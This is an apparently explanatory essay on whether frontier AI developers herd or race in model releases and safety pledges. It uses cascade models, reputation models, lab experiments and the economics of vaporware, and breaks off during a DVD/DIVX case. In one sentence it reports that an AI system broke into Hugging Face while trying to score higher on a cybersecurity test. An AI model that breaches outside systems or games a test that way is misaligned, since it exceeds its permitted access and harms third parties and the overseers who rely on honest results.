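# Do frontier AI developers herd in release timing and safety commitments?

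## What herding means, and what else makes developers act alike

In economics, herding means copying a decision that one would not have made alone. Economists have studied it mostly among investors, who often buy and sell the same things at the same time. Frontier AI developers also often act alike, releasing models within days of each other, training them in similar ways and publishing similar safety policies. Some of this may be copying, but racing, shared outside causes and coincidence can produce the same pattern.

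### The companies and their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four big ones in September 2026: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Meta is arguably a fifth. When it launched its Muse Wonder models in October, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called them "true frontier models" in an interview (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but their chief executives have said they are content for others to lead (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Chinese developers trail the American ones.

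Anyone counting near-simultaneous releases first has to decide which developers are at the frontier, and that group changes quickly. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that Google DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and put its odds of regaining the lead at zero. In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on a widely watched performance index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By late October, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the same index. A month later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still described the frontier as a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

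A developer typically trains a model and then has its own staff use it, often to write code and run experiments for the next model. It may then give limited access to selected outsiders, such as security researchers, before general release. The release date is the first day outside customers can generally use the model, but internal use can matter for safety well before then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build its successor, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column.

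Announcements are a poor guide to release dates. Google's chief executive said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but Fortune found that it still had not been released in September. Tiered access also makes release dates harder to determine. In the Gemini 4 comparison chart that the programmer Simon Willison described, Google offers the Hydrogen model to everyone, Neon to subscribers on two paid plans, and Carbon only to subscribers on the more expensive one. A model is generally released if anyone can buy a plan that includes it, but not if access is by invitation. Carbon therefore had not been generally released when it reached the top of the index, because Google still restricted it to selected users.

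A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might have to block such requests and protect the model against theft before releasing it. The main categories of danger are now familiar. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Unlike a law, a framework covers only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it.

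### What counts as herding

The standard test for herding is whether learning what others chose reverses one's own choice. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have stayed out but buys on learning that others are buying, or if she would have bought but stays out on learning that others are staying out. They give three reasons a rational investor might herd: other people's actions may reveal something they know, fund managers' pay and terms of employment may reward imitation, and some people like to conform.

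This test is too broad for companies that compete for customers. A developer that rushes out a model to beat a rival has reversed a decision after learning of someone else's, but it has not copied anyone's judgment. Bikhchandani and Sharma could set such cases aside because, in their view, direct effects of one investor's action on another's payoff matter little in financial markets, outside bank runs and the formation of markets. Those effects are everywhere among AI developers, so herding needs a narrower definition: choosing an action because others chose it, when one's own evidence and interests alone would have led to a different choice. A developer that rushes to avoid losing customers to a rival's launch is serving its own interests, so it is not herding. Executives who follow the crowd to protect their careers are herding if the company would have done better to wait.

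Management scholars often define herding more broadly. Lieberman and Asaba's *Why do firms imitate each other?* (2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others they believe are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, they imitate to keep up with competitors or to limit competition. Only information-based imitation is a form of herding in the narrow sense.

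Herding can be rational. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) conclude from three decades of theory that people who watch each other can pool what they know efficiently. They can also all make the same mistake. In an information cascade, each newcomer rationally ignores its private evidence and follows the earlier choices, so the group stops learning.

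### Two releases on the same Thursday

Suppose that two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each release a new model on the same Thursday. At least six explanations are possible.

Developers may release models on the same day by chance. Frontier developers release often, and Google released four Flash models in 106 days, about one a month from a single product line. If Alder and Birch each release twelve models a year, independently and spread evenly over 250 working days, they will share a release day 12 × 12 / 250 ≈ 0.58 times a year on average. Four such developers form six pairs, so they would have about three and a half shared days a year. If all four avoid Mondays and Fridays, they would have nearly six.

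Two companies may act alike because of the same outside event, such as a delivery from a shared chip supplier or a new law taking effect. Such events are common shocks, and Bikhchandani and Sharma call the resulting resemblance "spurious herding". In their example, interest rates rise suddenly and many investors sell shares without looking at one another. A common shock can also cause restraint. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced his company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If several developers had paused that week for the same reason, they could have done so without copying one another.

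Alder may have learned from Birch's published results. For example, Birch might have described a cheaper training method in January, which Alder's researchers reproduced and used to build a model. Alder could check Birch's evidence, and would have used the method even if Birch had shelved its own model. If Alder were herding, it would see only what Birch did and have to guess why. Learning from published results explains similar models better than it explains same-day releases.

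A race is another possibility. Alder hears that Birch plans to launch on Thursday and brings its own launch forward by a week. If Alder wants to launch first, this is preemption. It may instead want to launch alongside Birch, perhaps because reviewers compare the week's new models and ignore latecomers. That is strategic complementarity, in which an action benefits a company more when its rivals take it too. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told staff to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Altman may also have taken Anthropic's project as a sign that chatbots were worth building, but the haste points to preemption.

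The two companies may also have agreed on the date. Competitors rarely have much reason to agree to launch together. They have more reason to agree to wait, since each can then delay its release without losing customers to the other.

Herding would look different from all of these. For example, Alder's testers might find that its model is worryingly good at hacking and ask for two more months. Alder's executives then learn that Birch is about to release a similar model. They reason that Birch must have run the same tests and found nothing alarming, so they overrule their testers, even though Birch may not have run those tests.

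| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | About as many close dates as independent calendars produce | Dates that moved after news of a rival's plans |
| Common shock | A shared supplier, deadline or incident; other affected developers move too | Developers facing the same event stay put |
| Learning from published results | An earlier paper or test report; time to reproduce it; technical resemblance | The developer committed itself before the results came out |
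| Preemption or strategic complementarity | Moved dates, shortened testing, strongest reactions between rivals for the same customers | A firm date that predates any news of the rival |
| Open coordination | A joint statement, contacts between companies, ways to check compliance | Each company acts without any assurance about the others |
| Herding | A developer ignores its own test results or forecasts after seeing a rival's choice | Its own evidence already favored the choice |

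Timing helps to separate these. To copy a rival's launch on the same day, a company needs a leak or an early announcement, and a model that is ready. Bikhchandani and Sharma similarly argue that intentional herding on an individual stock is unlikely, because investors seldom see each other's holdings soon enough to react. AI companies do try to find out each other's plans. Reuters reported that while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, executives at both pressed their advisers for news of the other, and some banks working for both put up internal barriers to prevent leaks. Copying is still easier to detect when one company follows another after a few weeks than when both move on the same day.

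Statistics alone will not settle most cases. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that telling intentional from spurious herding may be impossible because so many factors can affect a decision. The New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) criticizes empirical researchers for simply looking for clusters of trades and calling them herds. Even after researchers account for public news, the remaining similarity could have several causes, and there is little data on what people believed when they decided. There are too few frontier developers for powerful statistical tests, but journalists, former employees and plaintiffs' lawyers have documented some of their decisions closely.

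### A real case with several explanations

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower AI development, according to Berkowitz's timeline. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time arguing that developers should pace their work on frontier models. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m.

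Their earlier positions matter more than the order of their statements, which suggests that three of them followed Amodei. Altman had said after the Hugging Face breach that developers might have to pace AI. He also said in an interview on September 11, the day before the essay, that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. His endorsement was hardly a reversal. Musk is a better candidate for herding, since he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Still, his public change of position does not show what he privately believed the day before, and a social media post commits a company to very little.

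The developers also faced a common shock. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the statements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. Members of Congress were also calling for action, with the midterm elections less than two months away. Strategic complementarity probably played a part too, since a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do the same. In July, senior employees of several developers had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

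Four paying subscribers saw open coordination and, within a week, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over what they called an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to rivals agreeing to do so, so their case depends on much the same distinction as the table. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of a prior agreement, because each leader could have read the essay that morning and decided independently.

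*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had again called for strict limits on the same day, November 30. That was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, which could explain the shared date without any copying but does less to explain the shared message. The message had been forming for months. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan by mid-July. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the government's role.

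### Why the cause matters

The right remedy depends on why developers act alike. Bikhchandani and Sharma illustrate copying on poor information with 100 investors, of whom 20 think an investment is good and 80 think it is bad. If the first few to decide happen to be optimists, several pessimists may revise their views and follow, and in the end most of the 100 invest. If they had pooled their assessments at the start, they would have stayed out. Sharing information would also prevent Alder's mistake. If Birch had to publish its safety tests, Alder's executives would see that Birch had run none for hacking and would have no reason to overrule their own staff.

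Publishing information does much less to stop a race. A developer may know exactly how risky its model is and release it anyway, because waiting would hand customers to a rival. Stopping a race requires changing the incentives, through a rule that binds everyone or an agreement that each company can trust. Amodei favors legislation, and in September he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold certain safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Coordinating without one does carry legal risk, however. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption.

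When a common shock makes developers act alike, there is no need for remedies against herding or racing. Suppose Alder and Birch released models on the same Thursday because the same supplier had delivered their chips in the same month. Publishing test results would not change the dates, and neither company was racing the other. A government worried about two launches in one day could add staff to test both models, or ask one company to wait a week.

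## Information cascades: the model and its tests

Economists published the first two versions of the theory of information cascades in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used the term informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992) used the term herd behavior in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In both, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

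Banerjee's example has two neighboring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners. Everyone initially gives A a 51% chance of being better. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favor B, but the one diner with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A. That cancels her own tip for B and leaves only the initial 51%, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 end up at A, although B is almost certainly better.

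If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm that her decision to ignore it does to later diners a "herd externality". This harm can be so large that all the diners, if they didn't yet know their places in line, might agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.

### The model step by step

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch start from even odds, so a cascade takes a little longer to form. Suppose companies decide in turn whether to adopt a new technology. Adopting costs 1/2, and the technology is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, with the same value for every company. Each company privately runs one test, which is right with probability 2/3. Companies see earlier decisions but not earlier test results. A company that finds both choices equally attractive tosses a coin.

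The first company follows its test, so its decision reveals the result. If the second company's test agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two tests disagree, they cancel out and the second company tosses the coin. When the technology is in fact good, there are four possibilities:

| First test | Second test | Probability | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 4/9 | Both adopt |
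| Positive | Negative | 2/9 | The first adopts, the second tosses a coin |
| Negative | Positive | 2/9 | The first rejects, the second tosses a coin |
| Negative | Negative | 1/9 | Both reject |

The second company copies the first in half of the coin tosses, so both companies adopt with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 and both reject with probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, one company adopts and the other rejects.

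Now suppose the first two companies adopted and the third company's test is negative. The probability of two adoptions is 5/9 if the technology is good and, by symmetry, 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds that it is good are 5 to 2 before the third test. The negative test halves those odds to 5 to 4, which still favor adoption, so the third company adopts. It would also have adopted after a positive test, so the fourth company learns nothing from its decision and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later company. Two rejections likewise start a cascade of rejections, which is the wrong cascade if the technology is good.

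If the first two companies choose differently, their tests must have disagreed, so the third company is in the same position as the first and the next pair faces the same probabilities. The chance that no cascade has begun is 2/9 after two companies, 4/81 after four and about 1 in 1,800 after ten. Since a cascade eventually starts, the chance that it is on the wrong choice is 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

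A company that ignored the others would be wrong a third of the time, and watching them hardly lowers that rate. Publishing the test results would help far more. If 101 results were published, most of them would point to the wrong answer less than once in a thousand times.

The figure of 2/7 depends on the assumption that an undecided company flips a coin. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that it follows its own test. Two matching decisions then reveal two matching test results, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 1/5. Cascades still form and still waste nearly all the later evidence.

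Better information can even make matters worse if it belongs to the company that moves first. Suppose that the first company's test is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right two thirds of the time. Every later company then follows the first, whatever its own test shows, so they are all wrong 30% of the time, slightly more often than before. The survey mentions the Talmud's account of an old remedy, in which judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the juniors could not simply follow their elders.

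### How one public fact can end a cascade

Companies that join a cascade add no new evidence. Only the first two decisions carried any information, so the odds in favor of the technology are still 5 to 2 after a thousand adoptions.

Suppose someone now publishes a negative result from an independent trial that is as reliable as one company's private test. The odds fall to 5 to 4. The next company has a reason to use its own test again, because it would adopt after a positive result, while a negative result would lower the odds to 5 to 8 and lead it to reject. A second rejection would start a cascade in the opposite direction. Even a negative result from a trial that was right only 56% of the time would be enough to make the next company use its own test.

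Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how much occasional public evidence helps. If each company's private test is right 75% of the time and nothing is published, the thousandth company is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. One public result per thousand companies, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. But a very noisy public result released before any company has decided can leave some companies worse off, because it makes the first decisions less informative.

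The 1992 paper describes a possible real case involving 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. Because a new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old seed, the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The case shows how quickly a popular choice can collapse, but the growers had eaten the corn by then, so they were not relying only on what their neighbors did.

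### Choosing by degrees

Cascades form easily in this model because companies have only two choices. Suppose instead that a company can invest any share of its budget and does best by matching that share to its confidence. If the tests are still right two-thirds of the time, the first company invests 67% after a positive result and 33% after a negative one. If the first company invested 67%, the second invests 80% after a positive result and 50% after a negative one. Each decision reveals a test result, so no cascade forms and later companies learn the truth.

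Limiting the choices can bring cascades back. If no company may invest more than 75%, once positive tests outnumber negative ones by three, even a company with a negative test is 80% confident and invests the maximum, so its decision no longer reveals its test result. Adding options does not always help. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn in their survey that an attractive middle option can make people settle on it too early.

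Unusually strong evidence also ends wrong cascades. In the basic model, a test can only double or halve the odds. But if companies occasionally get overwhelming evidence, one will eventually break with the crowd, and the others will notice. This can take a very long time if such evidence is rare.

### Choosing when to act

In the model described so far, everyone acts in a fixed order. In Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994), companies choose when to act. Some companies spot an opportunity to invest, which is a sign that conditions are good. They can invest now or wait to see whether others do. Waiting delays any return, and if everyone waits, nobody learns anything.

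Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper describe a version with two equally likely states, here called good times and bad times. Suppose there are two companies, and a project that costs 0.6 is worth 1 in good times and nothing in bad times. Each company has a 2/3 chance of spotting the project in good times and a 1/3 chance in bad times. A company that spots it is therefore 67% confident that times are good and expects a profit of about 0.07. Each round of delay reduces any profit by a tenth.

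A company would do better to wait and watch if the other were sure to invest as soon as it could, and better to invest immediately if the other were sure to wait. In equilibrium, each company with an opportunity invests immediately with probability 2/3, which makes investing immediately and waiting equally good.

Now suppose both companies have spotted the project:

- With probability 4/9, both invest immediately.
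- With probability 4/9, only one does. The other becomes 80% confident that times are good and invests in the next round.
- With probability 1/9, both wait. Each takes the other's inaction as bad news, and its confidence drops to 59%, just under the 60% it needs. Neither ever invests, even if times are good.

On average, the companies gain nothing from watching each other, because the loss from delay cancels the benefit. Chamley and Gale found that with very many companies, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a related model in which some companies have better information than others, and each company alone knows how good its own is. They all wait until the best-informed company acts, and then the rest follow immediately.

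This shows how herding can produce nearly simultaneous decisions, which the fixed-order model does not explain. However, it also predicts a lull before the rush, and it leaves out any reward for being first, which would make companies less willing to wait.

### Protecting a reputation

Managers may also copy one another to protect their standing in the job market. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers with this concern may ignore valuable information of their own, which can be rational for them even though it is wasteful for society.

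A numerical example shows why a shared mistake harms a manager's reputation less than a lone one. Suppose that half of all managers are able and make forecasts that are right 5/6 of the time. The other half just guess. Able managers see the same evidence, so their forecasts always match. Nobody knows who is able, including the managers. Employers compare two managers' forecasts with what happened.

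If both managers were wrong, each still has a 43% chance of being able, because able managers make the same mistakes. A manager who was wrong while her colleague was right has only an 11% chance. The chance is 65% for a manager who was right along with her colleague and 56% for one who was right alone. Suppose a manager's evidence contradicts her colleague's, and she can't tell which of them is right. Her reputation, measured as her chance of being able, will average 54% if she agrees with her colleague and 33% if she disagrees.

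Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required this overlap in able managers' mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally does not. Suppose forecasts are independent and everyone initially gives an investment a 55% chance of success. The first manager gets a favorable forecast and invests. The second gets an unfavorable one, which cancels the first and returns her estimate to 55%. If she only wants to be right, she invests, even if her company needs a 60% chance to break even. In this simple model, herding depends on the overlap only when the initial odds are exactly even.

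Testing for the two kinds of herding requires different evidence. In a pure cascade, the second company would copy the first even if its managers owned the whole business. A manager who copies to protect her reputation would copy less if nobody could compare her with her peers.

### Experiments with urns

The cascade model is easy to test in a laboratory, because the experimenter knows what private information everyone has. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), the experimenters used one urn with two light balls and one dark ball, and another with two dark balls and one light ball. They picked an urn at random without showing which it was. Six participants in turn privately drew a ball, put it back and publicly guessed the urn, earning money for a correct guess. A draw pointed to the right urn with probability 2/3, as in the example above. Cascades formed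 in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and also tried rewarding groups for majority decisions and individuals for matching the others' reports. They too observed many cascades.

Later work suggests that people follow others less readily than the model assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 such experiments. He looked at situations where, given how people actually played, a participant would have done best to follow the others against her own signal. A perfectly rational player would follow once the odds that her signal was wrong exceeded 1 to 1, but the average player followed only when they exceeded 2 to 1. Participants chose badly in most of these situations and, according to an earlier version of the paper, earned only 53% of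 what they could have, barely more than by choosing at random.

In the example with companies, the third company follows two adoptions against its own test when the odds that the test is wrong are only 5 to 4. The average participant in these experiments would not have joined the cascade at those odds. Following her own draw would have been a mistake for her, but it would have helped later participants by showing them what she had drawn.

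Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of participants' draws from the data, although the participants knew the true reliability. This could make rational play look irrational. According to FORRT's record of attempts to reproduce the study, when Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues used the true values, people still relied too much on their own draws, but by significantly less. The direction of the finding therefore looks sound, but the 2-to-1 figure may overstate the size of the effect.

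### Evidence from a stock market

In financial markets, unlike in the urn setup, prices move. If many people buy a share, its price rises, which gives someone with bad news about the company a better reason to sell. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, explains that theorists have found ways for cascades to form in markets, even though one might expect these price changes to stop herding altogether.

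Cipriani and Guarino's *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2014) measures herding in actual trades. In their model, informed traders know whether there has been any news about a company that day, but the dealer who sets the price does not. After a run of purchases, traders may be more convinced than the dealer that the news is good. The price then lags behind their beliefs, and even a trader with unfavorable private information may buy. Cipriani and Guarino fitted the model to trades in a single New York-listed stock, Ashland Inc., throughout 1995. On average, 2% of informed traders herded by buying and 4% by selling, and herding was much more common on some days. Herding distorted the price by an average of 4% of the stock's expected value.

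Those estimates come from a single stock and depend on the model, because nobody observed the traders' private information. They show that herding can be uncommon on average and still matter. The dealer's price limits herding among traders, but AI developers have no equivalent. They do compete for customers, which can encourage or discourage a second release.

### Do AI developers fit the model?

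Any answer is an inference from the cascade model's assumptions rather than a finding about a particular company. The most important assumption is that companies see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. This is mostly false for judgments about what AI models can do. Once an AI model is on sale, rivals can use it and run it through benchmarks (standard tests of performance). Employees who change companies also bring knowledge with them. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to sustain a wrong belief about capability for long.

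Judgments about safety testing are harder to see, so a cascade is more plausible here. Outsiders know that a company released a model and may be able to read its published test results, but they usually cannot tell how close the decision was, which tests the staff wanted but did not have time for, or whether anyone objected.

In the invented example, Alder overruled its worried testers because Birch was about to release a similar model. But if Alder starts from even odds and thinks Birch's testers are as good as its own, Birch's release only cancels the warning. Alder would need another reason to go ahead, such as a belief that Birch tests more carefully, a release by a third company, or a general presumption that new models are safe enough. Such a presumption is likely, because developers have released many models without a catastrophe. Even a slight presumption, like the 51% in Banerjee's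 restaurant example, would be enough for the second company to start copying.

Commercial pressure weakens the case. The cascade model assumes that each company cares only about whether its decision is correct, and gains nothing from what others do. If Birch was going to release its model for competitive reasons anyway, its release is weak evidence about safety. Suppose that each company always releases after a good test result but also releases half the time after a bad one. A single release then multiplies the odds that such models are safe by only 1.25, instead of 2. Four independent releases of this kind would be needed to outweigh one warning from Alder's own testers. An executive who treated one or two as enough would be overestimating the evidence, which companies in a rational cascade do not do.

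The companies' problems must also be similar. Birch's release is evidence about Birch's model, and Alder's may have different weaknesses. Copying makes more sense on general questions, such as whether two weeks of testing for help with biological weapons can be as informative as two months. Developers can also delay for a month, restrict a model to selected customers or disable a dangerous feature, rather than simply release or withhold it. As in the example with investment shares, outsiders could learn from these choices how worried a company is, provided that they can see the reason for them.

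With so few frontier developers, a single cascade would not waste much information. If four companies decide in turn with the two-thirds tests, the fourth is wrong about 30% of the time. If it could see all four test results, it would still be wrong 26% of the time. A cascade matters more if each company's decision hides a large body of evidence, or if the same mistaken standard carries over from one release to the next. Developers release models repeatedly, so they can learn from visible failures, but they learn much less from uneventful releases if the harm they fear is rare or slow to appear.

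The participants in Weizsäcker's data were reluctant to abandon evidence they had drawn themselves, and it is also unclear whether executives would be as stubborn. At an AI company, testers gather the evidence and executives decide, so executives may treat a warning as one more outside opinion. Reputation could also push them toward copying. An executive who holds back a model that turns out to be harmless looks overcautious if rivals have already released theirs, while one who releases a harmful model alongside everyone else can say that the whole industry missed the danger.

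Developers' response to new evidence could help distinguish a cascade from a race. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity based on rewards or penalties tends to grow stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade remains easy to break. Suppose independent researchers showed that a widely used safety test misses an important danger. Developers that had relied on the test only because others did should quickly return to their own evidence, and some should delay their releases. Developers that were racing would still have the same reason to hurry.

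## Announcing products early and choosing dates around rivals

Companies often talk about a product long before anyone can buy it. Such a preannouncement can persuade customers to wait, discourage a rival from building something similar, or give business partners time to prepare. Rivals also learn roughly when the product is coming, so they can choose their own dates to match or avoid it.

### Why a company announces before it can deliver

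Suppose a company wants an AI model to answer its customers' emails for the next 12 months. A model on sale today would save it $10,000 a month. Another developer promises to release one in three months that would save $16,000 a month. Installing a model is so expensive that the company will do it only once.

If the company buys now, it saves $120,000 over the year. If it waits and the better model arrives on time, it saves nothing for three months and then $144,000 over the other nine. If the better model never arrives, the company buys today's model three months late and saves only $90,000.

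| Customer's trust in the promise | Expected savings from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $103,500 | Buy now |
| 50% | $117,000 | Buy now |
| 75% | $130,500 | Wait |
| 100% | $144,000 | Wait |

The customer should wait if it thinks the promise is more than 56% likely to come true, so the developer can take a sale from its rival without having a product or the customer's full trust.

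The result depends heavily on the cost of switching. If the company could change models later for $5,000, it would buy today's model even if it fully trusted the promise, because three months of use is worth $30,000. Many AI customers are in roughly this position, since their software can often use another developer's model after modest changes and some testing. A promise should matter more to a customer who is about to sign a long contract or build its products around one developer's tools.

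Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. When a firm announces such a product early, some buyers may wait for it instead of buying the existing one. The existing product then gains fewer users, and the new one starts out with customers ready to buy it. Later buyers may join the new network because it is growing, which leaves owners of the old product stranded. Without the announcement, the old product might have built up too large a lead to overcome, so the date of an announcement can decide which product wins. Farrell and Saloner found that the announcement could raise or lower overall welfare, since the better technology may win sooner but owners of the old product lose out.

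### When the promise may be false

In Farrell and Saloner's model, every announcement is true and buyers believe it. Real announcements are less reliable, and the computer industry uses the word "vaporware" for products that arrive very late or never. In its long antitrust case against IBM, the Justice Department accused the company of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors. Economists who defended IBM replied that honest announcements help customers, and that a company caught lying would lose their trust.

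Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, modeled when a company would lie about the release date of an upgrade. The company will release the upgrade on one of three dates, and customers do not know which. If they expect it soon, they will pay extra for the company's existing product. A company that can deliver early tells the truth. One that will be late lies only if customers are likely to believe it, and lying uses up its reputation for honesty.

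Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in a paper also called *Vaporware*, worked out which companies have the most to lose from being caught lying about a coming product. In their model, a company launches two products, one after the other, and learns before each launch whether the product will be strong or weak. Customers are more willing to wait for a strong product, so the company always gains something in the short run by promising one. Customers would have no reason to believe the promise if there were only one product. But when there are two, customers who catch the company lying about the first will be less willing to wait for the second. A company whose second product is likely to be strong loses more when this happens, because it earns more from each customer who waits.

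Suppose, for example, that companies' chances of making a strong product are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and customers don't know any given company's chance. Each customer who waits brings in $11 if the product is strong and $7 if it is weak. Some customers would wait even for a weak product, while another 100 would wait only for a strong one. The share of those 100 who wait equals their confidence that the product will be strong.

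In equilibrium, companies with a better than even chance of making a strong product tell the truth. The rest always promise a strong product. Consider a company exactly on the borderline, whose first product is weak:

- If it promises a strong product, customers give the promise a 4/7 chance of being true. About 57 extra customers wait, and at $7 each they bring in $400.
- If it admits that the product is weak, it loses that $400. But customers then give its second product a 2/3 chance of being strong, compared with 2/9 if it had lied. About 44 more of them wait the second time, and at an average of $9 each they also bring in $400.

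Choi and colleagues proved that customers are better off on average when companies can make announcements, even if some are lies, because customers know to discount them. They assumed that one customer's purchase does not affect another's, so their proof does not cover the networks that Farrell and Saloner studied. They also assumed that customers judge the odds correctly.

A company may also announce a product early to discourage rivals from developing a competing one. *Truth or Consequences* (2001), by Bayus, Jain and Rao, treats vaporware this way. Suppose a rival would spend $4 million on development, and would earn $10 million if it had the market to itself but only $2 million if it had to share it. The rival will give up if it thinks the announced product is more than 75% likely to appear. Choi and colleagues object that Bayus and his coauthors assumed lying is costly without explaining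 why.

This tactic can backfire if nobody is sure that customers want the product. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company and a possible rival, each with a private estimate of the market. The established company may falsely announce a product to keep the rival out. But an announcement can also suggest that the company has seen evidence of strong demand, which gives the rival a reason to enter. As in the cascade model, the rival sees what the company does and has to guess why.

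Early announcements are unlikely to deter frontier developers from building general-purpose models, since each will train its next model whatever the others announce. They could more plausibly deter a startup, which might drop a specialized coding tool if a large developer says its chatbot will soon do the same job.

### How often announced products are late

Bayus and his coauthors examined 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 and found that 47% were more than three months late. Larger firms were less likely to be that late.

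Most of this lateness need not be deliberate. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% failed to finish on time, on budget and with every planned feature, and more than 30% were canceled. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan cite both figures in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004). They surveyed managers in computer hardware, software and telecommunications, and concluded that three kinds of factors are needed to explain delays: whether a company wants to be on time, whether anyone can hold it to its promise, and whether it can deliver.

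Wu and colleagues expected products to be delayed more when their announcements were aimed at a competitor. A company that rushes to answer a rival may announce a product it has barely started, or may later have to redesign the product to match the rival's. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (1999) in which about a quarter of preannouncements were responses to a rival's announcement or launch.

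Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that had missed their announced launch dates and found that news of the delay cut a company's market value by 5.25% on average. In *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but that investors ignored those a company could easily take back. This fits the idea that audiences can partly see through vaporware, although investors have more time and money to check a claim than most customers do.

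Announcing a product early can also hurt a company's own sales. Osborne Computer announced its next machine too early, customers stopped buying the current one, and the company filed for bankruptcy. AI subscriptions largely remove this danger, because someone who pays monthly for a chatbot usually gets the new model when it comes out and so has little reason to put off subscribing.

### Do customers and rivals respond?

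The DVD market provides a test of whether an announcement alone can slow a rival's sales. DVD players went on sale in the United States in early 1997. On September 8, 1997, Circuit City, then the country's leading electronics retailer, announced a competing system called DIVX, which did not go on sale until 1998. DIVX discs stopped playing 48 hours after the first viewing unless the owner paid again, and ordinary DVD players could not play them. Several film studios had promised to support DIVX, so early buyers of DVD players risked choosing the losing format.

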